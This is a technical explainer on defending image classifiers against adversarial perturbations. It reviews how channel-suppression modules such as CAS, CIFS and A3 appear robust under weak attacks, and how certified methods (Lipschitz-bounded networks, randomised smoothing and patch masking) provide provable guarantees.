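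Suppose there are two channels, one for cats and one for dogs, with auxiliary weights of (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". An image with activations of (1.0, 0.8) scores slightly higher for "cat", so the module multiplies the activations by (1, 0) and passes on (1.0, 0). If an attacker changes the activations to (0.85, 0.9), the module predicts "dog" and passes on (0, 0.9), which removes all the evidence for a cat. The later layers receive a clear signal in both cases, but the multiplication doesn't move the boundary between "cat" and "dog", which is still where the two auxiliary scores are equal.

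Using the correct class in step 3 may also let later layers learn to recognise the class from the multipliers alone, because each class has a different set. The final prediction would then largely repeat the auxiliary classifier's guess.

Yan and colleagues developed an alternative, channel-wise importance-based feature selection (CIFS), which relies less on a single guess. It also has a small classifier inside the network, which they call a probe, but it gets the multipliers from the probe's gradient:

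1. The probe computes a logit for every class.
2. The module adds up the k highest of these logits. During training, the correct class replaces the probe's first choice.
3. It computes the derivative gᵢ of this sum with respect to a uniform change in channel i. This is the channel's relevance.
4. A mask function turns each relevance into a non-negative multiplier.

Using the probe avoids having to differentiate through the whole network's gradient during training. That gradient would measure relevance more directly, but stacking several modules would then require derivatives of even higher order.

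They tried three mask functions on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. A steep sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−10gᵢ)), acts almost like a switch that turns off channels with negative relevance. A softplus function also gives larger multipliers to more relevant channels. A softmax does this more strongly, by setting each multiplier to

mᵢ = exp(gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ).

At the end of training, accuracy under PGD-20 was 46.64% without CIFS, 49.87% with the sigmoid, 50.38% with the softplus and 51.23% with the softmax. Accuracy on cats rose from 16.7% to 22.3% with the softmax. (The softmax multipliers add up to 1, so with 512 channels they average about 0.002. Larger weights in the next layer can undo this uniform part of the damping, so any benefit has to come from the differences between channels.)

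### Why CIFS uses the two highest classes

The number of classes in the sum affected accuracy, which the table gives in per cent for different values of k. In the last three columns, PGD-20 attacks either the probes alone or a combination of the probes' losses and the final loss.

| Classes used | No attack | Probes' accuracy, attack on probes | Final accuracy, attack on probes | Final accuracy, combined attack |
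|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.63 | 47.24 | 47.24 | 47.24 |
| 2 | 83.86 | 48.72 | 54.96 | 51.23 |
| 3 | 83.49 | 47.59 | 55.39 | 49.91 |

With k = 1, fooling the probe was enough to fool the whole network, as in the cat-and-dog example. With k = 2, about 6% of the images fooled the probe but not the whole network. Yan and colleagues explain that the correct class often ranks second when an attack succeeds. In a network without CIFS, the correct class had the highest score on 46.62% of images under PGD-20, and one of the two highest on 71.71%.

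Another possible reason is that, if the probe is linear, the formula makes a channel's relevance the sum of its weights for the top two classes. The order of the two classes doesn't affect this sum, so an attacker who only swaps them leaves the multipliers unchanged. But the same symmetry prevents the module from favouring the correct class over its closest rival. It can only suppress channels that support neither class, and the later layers must choose between the two.

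The 71.71% figure is probably too optimistic. PGD-20 raises the loss, and it succeeds as soon as one wrong class overtakes the correct one. An attacker who knows that CIFS uses the top two classes would try to push the correct class into third place, so that the multipliers no longer depend on it. Yan and colleagues attacked the probes through the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which has no term for the correct class's rank.

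### Attacking the auxiliary classifiers

They did let the attacker choose how much effort to spend on each part of the network. If ℓ is the cross-entropy loss of the final prediction and ℓ_aux is the average loss of the classifiers inside the modules, the attack tries to raise

(ℓ + βℓ_aux) / (1 + β).

At β = 0, the attack targets only the final prediction, and a larger β shifts it towards the modules. Earlier tests of CAS used the same β for the attack as for training. Yan and colleagues tried seven settings and also attacked each module separately. The table gives the percentage accuracy of adversarially trained ResNet-18s, each with two modules, on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 with a budget of 8/255.

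| Target of the attack | CAS | CIFS |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.73 | 83.86 |
| Final prediction only | 88.45 | 52.64 |
| Final prediction and modules, β = 2 | 49.76 | 51.23 |
| Both modules only | 47.06 | 51.45 |
| First module only | 45.29 | 54.96 |
| Second module only | 87.87 | 52.30 |

Without any CAS module, the network kept 46.62% accuracy. An ordinary PGD attack on the final prediction of the CAS network therefore made adversarial training look 42 percentage points better than it was, and left accuracy higher than on clean images. When the attack targeted the first module, accuracy fell below that of the network without CAS. Other attacks gave the same result. Under the C&W attack, a version of PGD that uses Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, the CAS network's accuracy was 88.52% when the attack targeted the final prediction and 44.18% when it targeted the first module, compared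 with 45.95% for the network without CAS.

The way CAS selects its multipliers probably explains the large difference. CAS picks the class with the highest auxiliary score, which is a discrete choice, like rounding. The gradient of the final loss is therefore computed with the multipliers held fixed, and it contains no information about how to change the auxiliary classifier's guess. If the later layers mostly repeat that guess, an attack using this gradient has little chance of success. The auxiliary classifier's own loss doesn't depend on the discrete choice, so its gradient can be used to change the guess.

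This experiment separates a real reduction in sensitivity from an apparent one more clearly than most, because only the loss changed while the network, budget and number of steps stayed the same. The researchers who ran it were also promoting a rival method, so they had a reason to look for a strong attack. The evaluation with β = 2 overestimated accuracy by more than 4 points and ranked CAS above adversarial training alone, although it had seemed reasonable because it included the modules.

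CIFS did much better in this test. The weakest and strongest attacks differed by less than 4 points, and attacking only the final prediction was nearly as effective as the best combination. CIFS's multipliers can also change abruptly. With a linear probe, which CIFS uses in the last block, they stay constant until a different pair of classes has the two highest scores. But an attack can succeed by swapping the top two classes, which leaves the multipliers unchanged. This may be why the gradient of the final loss was still useful.

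In *FACM*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) also attach an auxiliary classifier to each of several layers. They add networks that try to clean the image, and average the predictions of a randomly chosen subset. They argue that adversarial examples mainly corrupt the last layer, while intermediate layers retain useful features of the correct class. They offer a proof that attacks affect intermediate layers less, but it shows only that an image *can* fool the final classifier while an auxiliary one still classifies it correctly. This is likely when the attack ignores the auxiliary classifiers, as the first attack on CAS did. An attacker who includes the auxiliary classifiers in the loss has no reason to leave the intermediate features intact.

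### Scaling every activation separately

CAS and CIFS multiply a whole channel by one number. Element-wise scaling gives each position in each channel its own multiplier, because a suppressed channel may still contain useful information. Otherwise, it works much like CAS. An auxiliary linear classifier scores the classes using all the activations in one layer, and its weights for the highest-scoring class become the multipliers.

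*Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks Using Element-Wise Activation Scaling* reports very large gains. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, accuracy rose from 44.33% to 64.84% under PGD-20 and from 44.70% to 82.35% under C&W. The improved C&W accuracy is only about 2 points below the network's 84.73% accuracy on clean images.

An appendix to the same paper shows that most of this gain disappears when the attack puts more weight on the auxiliary classifier's loss. Both training and the attack added this loss to the final loss, with a weight λ. The headline results used λ = 0.01, so the auxiliary classifier barely affected the attack. The table gives the same trained network's accuracy in per cent as the attacker raises λ.

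| Weight λ in the attack | C&W | PGD-20 | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.60 | 85.33 | 86.09 |
| 0.01 | 82.35 | 64.84 | 65.78 |
| 0.1 | 60.91 | 56.22 | 63.29 |
| 0.5 | 47.90 | 47.55 | 62.71 |
| 1 | 46.95 | 46.99 | 62.71 |
| 10 | 46.79 | 46.66 | 62.71 |
| Network without the module | 44.70 | 44.33 | 61.09 |

The gain under C&W shrinks from 37.65 points to 2.09. On a larger WideResNet, the module raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 47.06% to 59.90% at λ = 0.01, but only to 47.19% at λ = 10. The paper correctly observes that accuracy remains higher with the module than without it, but the main tables alone would give readers a very different impression of the size of the gain.

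The weak attack may also have influenced the choice of defence. The researchers selected λ by comparing the robust accuracy of networks trained with different values. They seem to have attacked each network using the λ it was trained with, since the headline results match the row for 0.01. Under C&W, networks trained at 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 kept 82.35%, 60.83%, 52.59% and 49.3% accuracy. These figures are close to those in the table above, where only the attack changed, so choosing the smallest λ probably meant choosing the weakest attack.

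### Conflicting AutoAttack results

Published AutoAttack results for these modules differ, although a standard attack should make the modules easier to compare. The table gives the percentage accuracy of adversarially trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. The first row is from Yan and colleagues, who used two of AutoAttack's components, APGD and Square Attack, on 2,000 images. The second is from Gonçalves and colleagues, who trained the networks again and ran all four components.

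| Evaluation | No module | CAS | CIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two components, 2,000 images | 44.00 | 42.70 | 46.20 |
| All four components | 44.28 | 43.40 | 43.65 |

Both evaluations found that CAS makes the network slightly less robust, but CIFS gained 2.2 points in one and lost 0.6 in the other. That gain is only 44 images out of 2,000, so some of it may be due to chance. The omitted components may also have found errors that the other two did not. The retrained CIFS network was about 3 points less accurate on clean images than the original, so differences in training could also have contributed to the different results.

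In a third evaluation, the element-wise scaling paper ran one version of APGD and Square Attack, and reported 39.35% accuracy without a module and 65.31% with CAS. The CAS figure is more than 20 points above either one in the table. None of the three papers specifies whether AutoAttack targeted the auxiliary classifiers or only the final prediction, and for CAS that choice could easily make a difference of this size.

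Gonçalves and colleagues also tested CAS and CIFS on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes), using two network architectures and three kinds of adversarial training. In all 18 combinations, both modules lowered accuracy under AutoAttack compared with the same network without a module. They often raised accuracy under PGD, for example from 49.12% to 51.30% when CIFS was added to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers were comparing these modules with their own competing method, but such a consistent result is hard to attribute to chance.

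### Less overfitting during adversarial training

Adversarial training can overfit. After a certain point the training loss continues to fall, but accuracy on adversarial versions of new images gets worse. Yan and colleagues mainly compared networks at the end of 120 epochs, by which time the network without CIFS had already declined. They also reported each network's accuracy at its best epoch. These are the figures for PGD with 100 steps, in per cent:

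| Network and data | Module | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | None | 49.47 | 44.72 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | CIFS | 49.76 | 48.70 |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | None | 54.17 | 47.08 |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | CIFS | 52.03 | 51.51 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | None | 47.59 | 45.81 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | CIFS | 48.36 | 47.49 |

On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, CIFS raised accuracy by 4 points at the last epoch but by only 0.3 at the best one. The WideResNet without CIFS was 2.1 points more robust at its best epoch than the one with it. CIFS therefore seems to work mostly by reducing overfitting. This is useful, but an engineer could get most of the same benefit by monitoring robust accuracy on images held out of training and stopping earlier.

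Yan and colleagues defend the last-epoch comparison on the grounds that adversarial training is prone to overfitting. They suggest that CIFS reduces the network's capacity by suppressing redundant channels. If so, that could explain both the slower overfitting and the lower peak on the WideResNet. It would also mean that the benefit doesn't depend on having found the channels that attacks exploit.

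CIFS doesn't help with every kind of adversarial training. Adding it to a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, a variant that separately penalises differences between the predictions for clean and perturbed images, lowered accuracy under the 100-step attack from 48.83% to 43.65%. This is evidence against the hypothesis, since suppressing harmful channels should help whichever training method produced them. However, Gonçalves and colleagues found almost no difference with the same combination (50.48% without CIFS and 50.47% with it), so the large drop may be due to a poor choice of settings.

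### Separating and recalibrating features

Kim and colleagues objected in 2023 that suppressing non-robust features discards useful information. Their method, Feature Separation and Recalibration (FSR), uses a learned mask to divide a layer's activations into a robust and a non-robust part. It keeps the robust part and passes the non-robust part through a few additional layers, which learn to recover information that helps identify the correct class. FSR then combines the output of these layers with the robust part.

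FSR is differentiable and doesn't need to pick a class before choosing its multipliers, so it avoids the jump in CAS. Gonçalves and colleagues found that it raised the ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 44.28% to 45.92%. It helped in 14 of their 18 combinations and hurt in the other four. They object that the recalibration layers are much like any other layers, so it is hard to tell whether the gain comes from separating the features or from the extra parameters. A network with extra layers but no separation would be a useful comparison.

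### Amplified activations as a bad example

The module that Gonçalves and colleagues proposed, Activation Amplification and Attenuation (A3), has far fewer parameters. It also uses a learned mask to divide the channels into two groups, but then rescales both groups by a fixed formula:

1. Average each channel over the image and multiply the averages by a learned matrix.
2. Turn each result into a mask value mᵢ between 0 and 1, with a steep function that pushes most values close to one end or the other.
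3. Add up the absolute activations of all channels to get s₁, and those of the masked channels (where mᵢ is close to 1) to get s₂.
4. Compute f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁), which always lies between 0 and 1.
5. Give each masked channel a scale of f and every other channel a scale of 1 − f.
6. Multiply each channel by 1 minus its scale to attenuate it, or by 1 plus its scale to amplify it.

If s₁ is 999 and s₂ is 99, then f = ln 100 / ln 1000 = 2/3. Attenuation multiplies the masked channels by 1/3 and the others by 2/3, while amplification multiplies the masked channels by 5/3 and the others by 4/3. Every multiplier stays between 0 and 2, so no channel can more than double.

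The deployed network always attenuates. During training, the network also computes an amplified version as a negative example. One extra loss term applies when the attenuated network has a higher loss on an adversarial image than the amplified network has on the clean one. A second term encourages the attenuated logits of the clean and adversarial images to point in the same direction, and the amplified logits to point in a different direction.

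With ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, A3 raised the ResNet-18's accuracy from 49.12% to 58.66% under PGD-20 and from 44.28% to 47.28% under AutoAttack. Adding A3 raised accuracy under AutoAttack in all 18 combinations, by between 0.9 and 4.3 points. A3 also beat every other module tested, except in two of the Tiny ImageNet comparisons, where the EMFF module did better.

### What attenuation adds at test time

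Gonçalves and colleagues experimentally separated the effect of training with A3 from the effect of attenuating the activations afterwards. The table gives the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18's accuracy in per cent. The rows from "A3, attenuating" to "Only masked channels kept" show different test-time settings, and the last three rows show networks trained with a changed version of A3.

| Network | No attack | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack |
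|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.04 | 49.12 | 48.19 | 44.28 |
| A3, attenuating | 84.37 | 58.66 | 52.33 | 47.28 |
| A3, switched off | 85.11 | 51.56 | 51.62 | 46.72 |
| A3, amplifying | 84.16 | 50.38 | 50.69 | 45.92 |
| Masked channels removed | 85.04 | 51.02 | 51.22 | 46.55 |
| Only masked channels kept | 32.40 | 19.65 | 16.34 | 15.13 |
| f = s₂/s₁, without logarithms | 84.12 | 51.95 | 51.22 | 46.85 |
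| Mask values of exactly 0 or 1 | 83.93 | 52.23 | 51.28 | 46.83 |
| A3 after the first block, not the last | 85.27 | 52.12 | 51.40 | 47.02 |

Switching attenuation on at test time added 7.10 points under PGD-20 but only 0.56 under AutoAttack. Of the 3-point gain over adversarial training alone under AutoAttack, 2.44 points remained with the module switched off. Training with A3 had therefore made the rest of the network more robust, and the rescaling itself contributed little to the AutoAttack gain.

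The changed versions of A3 show the same pattern. The standard version beats them by more than 6 points under PGD-20 but by less than half a point under AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues use these comparisons to justify the logarithms, the soft mask and the position of the module, but under AutoAttack none of those choices matters much on this network.

Attenuation may make PGD less effective by spreading the cross-entropy gradient more evenly across the wrong classes. The gradient pushes the image towards each wrong class in proportion to that class's probability. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 3, its closest rival has 2 and eight other classes have 0. The rival receives 48% of the push. If attenuation halves all the logits, the prediction stays the same but the rival receives only 25%, and more of the push goes towards classes that are unlikely to win. A margin loss concentrates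 on the closest rival regardless of the logits' scale.

The results fit this explanation. With A3 switched off or amplifying, accuracy was almost the same under PGD-20 and C&W. With A3 attenuating, accuracy was over 6 points higher under PGD-20 than under C&W. Attenuation also made the network less confident. Its average probability for correct predictions on clean images was 71%, compared with 95% with amplification.

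In the network trained with A3, some adversarial images produced unusually small activations at the module's input, and attenuation moved these close to zero. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that the perturbation causes these patterns and A3 then suppresses them. But PGD could also be raising the loss by shrinking the network's output. If all ten logits are equal, each class has a probability of 10% and the loss is ln 10, or about 2.3. An image that the network classifies confidently has a much lower loss, so an attack can raise the loss considerably this way without any wrong class overtaking the correct one. Multiplying the logits by a large constant inside the attack's loss would help to test both explanations.

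The 2.44 points from training are more convincing, because the switched-off network is an ordinary ResNet-18, on which AutoAttack normally works well. But they may partly reflect reduced overfitting, as with CIFS. Gonçalves and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and don't report a separate comparison at each network's best epoch.

### The evidence against masked gradients in A3

Gonçalves and colleagues chose a differentiable mask because an attack had defeated k-winners-take-all by getting around its jumps. In an appendix, they checked A3 for three signs of gradient masking. Accuracy fell as they increased the number of PGD steps from 1 to 200, and also as they increased the budget from 2/255 to 64/255. Square Attack was weaker than each of AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks.

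A3 passes all three checks, so severe masking of the kind found in CAS is unlikely, but a milder form is still possible. The gap between accuracy under PGD-20 and under AutoAttack is 4.8 points for adversarial training alone, 4.8 for A3 switched off and 11.4 for A3 with attenuation. Attenuation somehow makes PGD a less reliable measure of robustness, even though PGD still gets stronger with more steps and larger budgets.

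A differentiable mask can also have a useless gradient. Apart from random noise, A3's mask value is σ(u/0.1), where u is the output of the learned matrix. At u = 2 this is σ(20), which is saturated, so the computed derivative is zero. An attack would still get a gradient through the activations, but none through the mask. The paper doesn't report how large u usually is, or whether the random noise in the mask stays on after training. If the noise does stay on, an attack should average its gradient over many draws.

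Gonçalves and colleagues report no attack designed for A3. An adaptive attack could replace the 0.1 in the mask function with a larger number while computing gradients, much as Brendel and Bethge lowered the gain of saturated sigmoid units. It could build adversarial examples on the network with attenuation switched off, where PGD-20 and C&W agree, and test them with attenuation switched on. It could also add a loss term that pushes the mask towards the channels that identify the correct class, since accuracy collapses when the network loses them. CAS seemed to improve on adversarial training until another group designed an attack against its module, so the half a point that A3 still gains from attenuation needs the same kind of test.

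## Limits on influence that hold by construction

Attacks such as those on A3 give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, whereas certificates give a lower bound. A certificate is a proof, calculated from the network's weights and its output on one image, that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the prediction. The calculation involves no attack, so gradients that are useless to an attacker can't inflate the result, though a certified network may still have them.

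This kind of certificate requires a limit on sensitivity that holds at every input. A Lipschitz constant provides one, but a gradient penalty does not. Goodfellow's staircase model has no finite Lipschitz constant, so it couldn't be certified this way.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

If a network's logit vector F has Lipschitz constant L in the l2 norm, then a perturbation δ changes the logits by a vector Δ of length at most L‖δ‖₂.

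The attacker wants to use this movement to close the margin between the predicted class and its closest rival. The best way is to lower the predicted class's logit and raise the rival's by the same amount, leaving the others alone. Each of the two then changes by ‖Δ‖₂/√2, so the margin falls by 2‖Δ‖₂/√2 = √2‖Δ‖₂. No perturbation can therefore reduce the margin by more than √2 L‖δ‖₂, and the prediction is safe as long as

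‖δ‖₂ < margin / (√2 L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius, which takes one pass through the network to compute. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, gives the corresponding formula for other norms.

Most papers use an l2 budget of 36/255, or about 0.141 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. With L = 1, certifying an image at that budget requires a margin of √2 × 0.141, or about 0.2, while a budget of 1 requires about 1.41.

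Uniform damping doesn't change the certified radius, because it shrinks the margin and L by the same factor. A large margin alone doesn't make a classifier robust. Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-56 with a Lipschitz-bounded network on one CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet's margin was 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The bounded network had a certified radius of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34 if L = 1.

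A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and certifies at the stated budget.

### Keeping every layer within the bound

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a general neural network is NP-hard, so people bound each layer and multiply the bounds. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU has a constant of 1.

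The product can be far too large because it assumes that every layer stretches the same perturbation as much as it can. Take one layer that doubles the first feature and halves the second, followed by another that halves the first and doubles the second. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged and the true constant is 1. Ten such pairs give a product of over a million, and certified radii a million times too small. (The same problem affects sparse projections, since Steunou and colleagues have only a product bound for the neural network they tested.)

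Orthogonal matrices avoid most of this slack. They rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, so a linear layer with an orthogonal matrix has a constant of exactly 1 in every direction. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) also notes that the product of the layers' constants becomes a meaningful bound under orthogonality constraints.

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, approached orthogonality with a penalty. For each weight matrix W, they added

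(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²

to the training loss, using the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero only when W preserves lengths. But it competes with the classification loss, and Brau and colleagues note that training can afford only a few correction steps per update. The matrices end up close to orthogonal, which lowers sensitivity without strictly enforcing a bound of 1.

Later methods build the constraint into the layer. One of them learns an unrestricted matrix θ and uses the matrix exponential exp(θ − θᵀ) as the weights, which is always orthogonal. In two dimensions this is a rotation by some angle a, and training can choose any a without breaking the bound. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, used reflections instead:

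W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V is unrestricted apart from needing independent columns. If V is the single column (1, 1), this matrix turns (3, 1) into (−1, −3), which has the same length. The network they built from these layers is called BRONet. Other designs allow a layer to shrink some directions, as long as it stretches none.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, update the orthogonal matrix directly. Each training step multiplies it by another matrix that is very nearly orthogonal, and at the end of each epoch they replace the result with the closest orthogonal matrix. They also prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, with or without flipping its sign. They therefore replace convolutions with one-position shifts of some channels, and use the orthogonal matrices to mix the channels.

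The activation function also matters, because ReLU stays within the bound but has zero slope for negative inputs, so the network loses part of the signal at every layer. BRONet sorts its activations in pairs, and LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of its channels. Both operations preserve the length of the gradient almost everywhere, whereas a saturated network shrinks it.

Standard transformers don't fit this scheme. An attention layer multiplies its input by weights that depend on the input, so its slope has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

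### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

A network with L = 1 can still have tiny margins, in which case its certificates are correct but useless. Training therefore has to encourage large margins, for example by subtracting an offset from the correct class's logit before computing the loss. Lai and colleagues also reduced the loss on images that already had a comfortable margin, because a bounded network has limited capacity and can't give every image a large margin.

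These are some of the highest published results for Lipschitz-bounded networks, in per cent. "Generated images" means the training data included pictures from a diffusion model.

| Network and data | Generated images | No attack | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, CIFAR-10 | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
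| BRONet, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| BRONet, ImageNet | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

Hu and colleagues trained another ImageNet network for a budget of 1. It had 41.0% accuracy on clean images and 22.4% certified accuracy. The earlier network they compare it with had 18.8% clean accuracy and 14.2% certified accuracy.

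Certified networks now lose little clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks reach about 95%, but they still lose a lot on ImageNet. The ordinary Swin Transformer that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used had 84.2% accuracy on clean images, 27 points more than the best certified network in the table.

Size helps, but not by much at the smallest budget. LipNeXt's ImageNet network has two billion parameters and BRONet's has 86 million, but LipNeXt's certified accuracy at 36/255 is only half a point higher. LipNeXt was trained without generated images, so it may have room to improve. More data helps on CIFAR-10. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy, so each further gain takes more additional data than the last.

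Bounded layers are not the only way to get an l2 certificate. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image and returns the class that wins the most votes. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top two classes have probabilities p and q, the certified radius is

(σ/2)(Ψ⁻¹(p) − Ψ⁻¹(q)),

where Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. Smoothing works with any base classifier, however steep, because averaging over the noise limits how quickly the votes can change. But the probabilities are estimates from samples, so a certificate can be wrong by chance. Hu and colleagues put the usual error rate below 0.1%, at a cost of thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network for each image.

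### Certificates and attacks at the same budget

Lai and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on a smaller BRONet, which had 81.1% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. They used the same l2 budgets as for the model's certificates.

| l2 budget | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9 | 76.1 |
| 72/255 | 55.3 | 69.7 |
| 108/255 | 40.4 | 62.6 |

The true worst-case accuracy lies between the two columns, which differ by only 6 points at 36/255 but by 22 at 108/255. Some of this gap must come from attacks that missed adversarial examples or from certificates that are too conservative, but how much comes from each can't be determined from these figures. Certificates are expected to be conservative because they are calculated as if the margin fell at the fastest permitted rate all the way to the boundary.

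BRONet's 70.6% is not directly comparable with the 47% that PGD-trained networks kept in Athalye and colleagues' tests, because those networks faced a much stronger attack, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. BRONet's l2 budget of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 0.65/255, less than one brightness step. Changing each value by 8/255 gives an l2 length of about 1.74, more than twelve times BRONet's budget.

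An l2 certificate could in principle cover the l-infinity attack, but with L = 1 it would need a margin of 1.74 × √2, or about 2.5. In one of Lai and colleagues' experiments, no training image had a margin above 2.0. When they attacked the larger BRONet with an l-infinity version of AutoAttack, its accuracy was 68.8% at 2/255 and 21.0% at 8/255.

Networks designed for l-infinity certificates do better at the larger budget, 8/255. One such method, SABR, had 35.7% accuracy under attack and 35.3% certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. Its clean accuracy was only 52.0%. At 2/255, SABR had 65.8% accuracy under attack and BRONet was 3 points higher, although BRONet had no l-infinity certificate.

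### Capping the votes of image regions

A sticker on a traffic sign is a different kind of perturbation. It covers a small part of the image, but the attacker can print anything on it. Patch attacks like this are usually limited by area. *CertMask* (2025), for example, considers square patches that cover 1%, 2% or 3% of an ImageNet picture, at any location and with any content.

A designer can limit a patch's influence by classifying many small windows of the image separately and adding up their votes. Most windows don't overlap the patch, so it can't change their votes. The few that do could still produce enormous scores, so the classifier has to limit those. Clipped BagNet restricts each window's vote to a fixed range, while PatchGuard masks windows whose votes look suspiciously strong. Clipping is much like the weight caps on spam filters, except that it limits a window's output, whatever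 the attacker puts there.

The guarantee follows from counting windows. Suppose each window is r pixels wide, successive windows start s pixels apart, and the patch is p pixels wide. A window overlaps the patch only if it starts within a stretch of p + r − 1 positions, so along each side of the image the patch touches at most (p + r − 1)/s windows, rounded up. The total is the square of that number:

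k = ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉².

A picture of 224×224 pixels, with windows 17 pixels wide that start every 8 pixels, has 26 × 26 = 676 windows. A patch 32 pixels wide covers about 2% of the picture and touches at most (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6 windows in each direction, or k = 36 in total.

If clipping keeps every vote between 0 and 1, the worst patch lowers k = 36 votes for the leading class from 1 to 0 and raises 36 votes for its rival from 0 to 1. This reduces the lead by 2k = 72 votes, so any lead of more than 72 guarantees the prediction against every patch of that size, whereas no lead would be large enough without clipping.

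This rule is based on the worst case for the touched windows, and checking their actual votes can tighten it. Suppose the lead is only 60, but wherever the patch goes, the 36 windows it touches give at most 20 votes to the leading class and at least 4 to the rival. The leading class can then lose at most 20 votes and the rival can gain at most 32, so the lead shrinks by at most 52 and the prediction is safe.

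Smaller windows reduce k, but each one covers less of the object. With windows one pixel wide, the patch in the example would touch 16 of them, and no classifier could recognise much from a single pixel.

### Masking the patch before classification

PatchCleanser, from 2022, runs an ordinary classifier on copies of the image, each with one area masked. The masks are large enough and close enough together that, for any possible patch, at least one mask covers it completely. If all the predictions agree, PatchCleanser returns that class. Otherwise, it takes each mask that gave a minority prediction and adds every other mask to it in turn. If all of these two-mask predictions match the minority prediction, it returns that class. If no minority prediction passes this test, it returns the majority class.

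The result is guaranteed if the classifier is correct on the clean image under every pair of masks, including each mask on its own. One mask, M, covers the patch and removes the attacker's pixels, so the classifier is right under M and the masks can't all agree on a wrong class. A wrong minority prediction fails its test, because adding M to its mask restores the correct class. If the correct class is in the minority, the prediction under M passes its test. The attacker has no influence on the masked predictions that decide the outcome, so the classifier doesn't need small windows or a low slope.

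Certified accuracy then depends on how well the classifier handles masked images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested this on German traffic signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With ordinary training, a convolutional network and a ResNet-50 had certified accuracies of 1.7% and 4.8%. After training to handle masked images, they reached 53.5% and 60.0% under the same defence. Their accuracy on clean images fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points.

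Accuracy under actual patches improved much less. With ordinary training, PatchCleanser slightly lowered this accuracy, from 76.1% to 72.8% for one network and from 76.6% to 74.6% for the other, because the masks caused mistakes. With mask-aware training, accuracy reached 80.9% and 85.7%. The attack targeted the network without the defence, so these two figures could be much too high. The certified figures don't have this weakness, but they come from a single training run per setting and 2,000 of the 12,630 test images. Certifying an image took 666 passes through the network, as 36 single masks and their 630 pairs would require.

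Newer work tries to improve the masks and extend the guarantee. *CertMask* proposes a set of masks whose coverage it calls theoretically optimal. *MRCert* (2026) deals with images that may already contain a patch when they reach the deployed classifier. This is harder than certifying a clean test image, because the operator can't check how the classifier would have behaved on the original. *MRCert* compares itself with PatchCURE and VOT-CrossCert, which it treats as the state of the art in masking and smoothing-based defences respectively.

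Patch certificates and l2 certificates cover almost entirely different attacks. Turning a black 32×32 square white in all three colour channels is a change with an l2 length of about 55, far beyond any radius in the ImageNet results. A guarantee against patches does not cover a change of one brightness step to every pixel, a larger patch, or two patches if the proof assumes one.

### Errors in the certifier

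A proof about a network gives no protection if the program that applies the proof has a bug. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports several such bugs in the published code for GloRo, a well-known method for training and certifying Lipschitz-bounded networks.

One bug affected networks with small weights. Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network with no special robustness, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. The network's behaviour stayed essentially the same because the two changes cancel. But the program computed a Lipschitz constant that was far too small, and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an l2 budget of 1.58. They then found adversarial examples within that budget for 8,682 of the test images that the program had certified. Rescaling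 had again made a network look robust, this time by causing an error in the certifier instead of making an attack fail.

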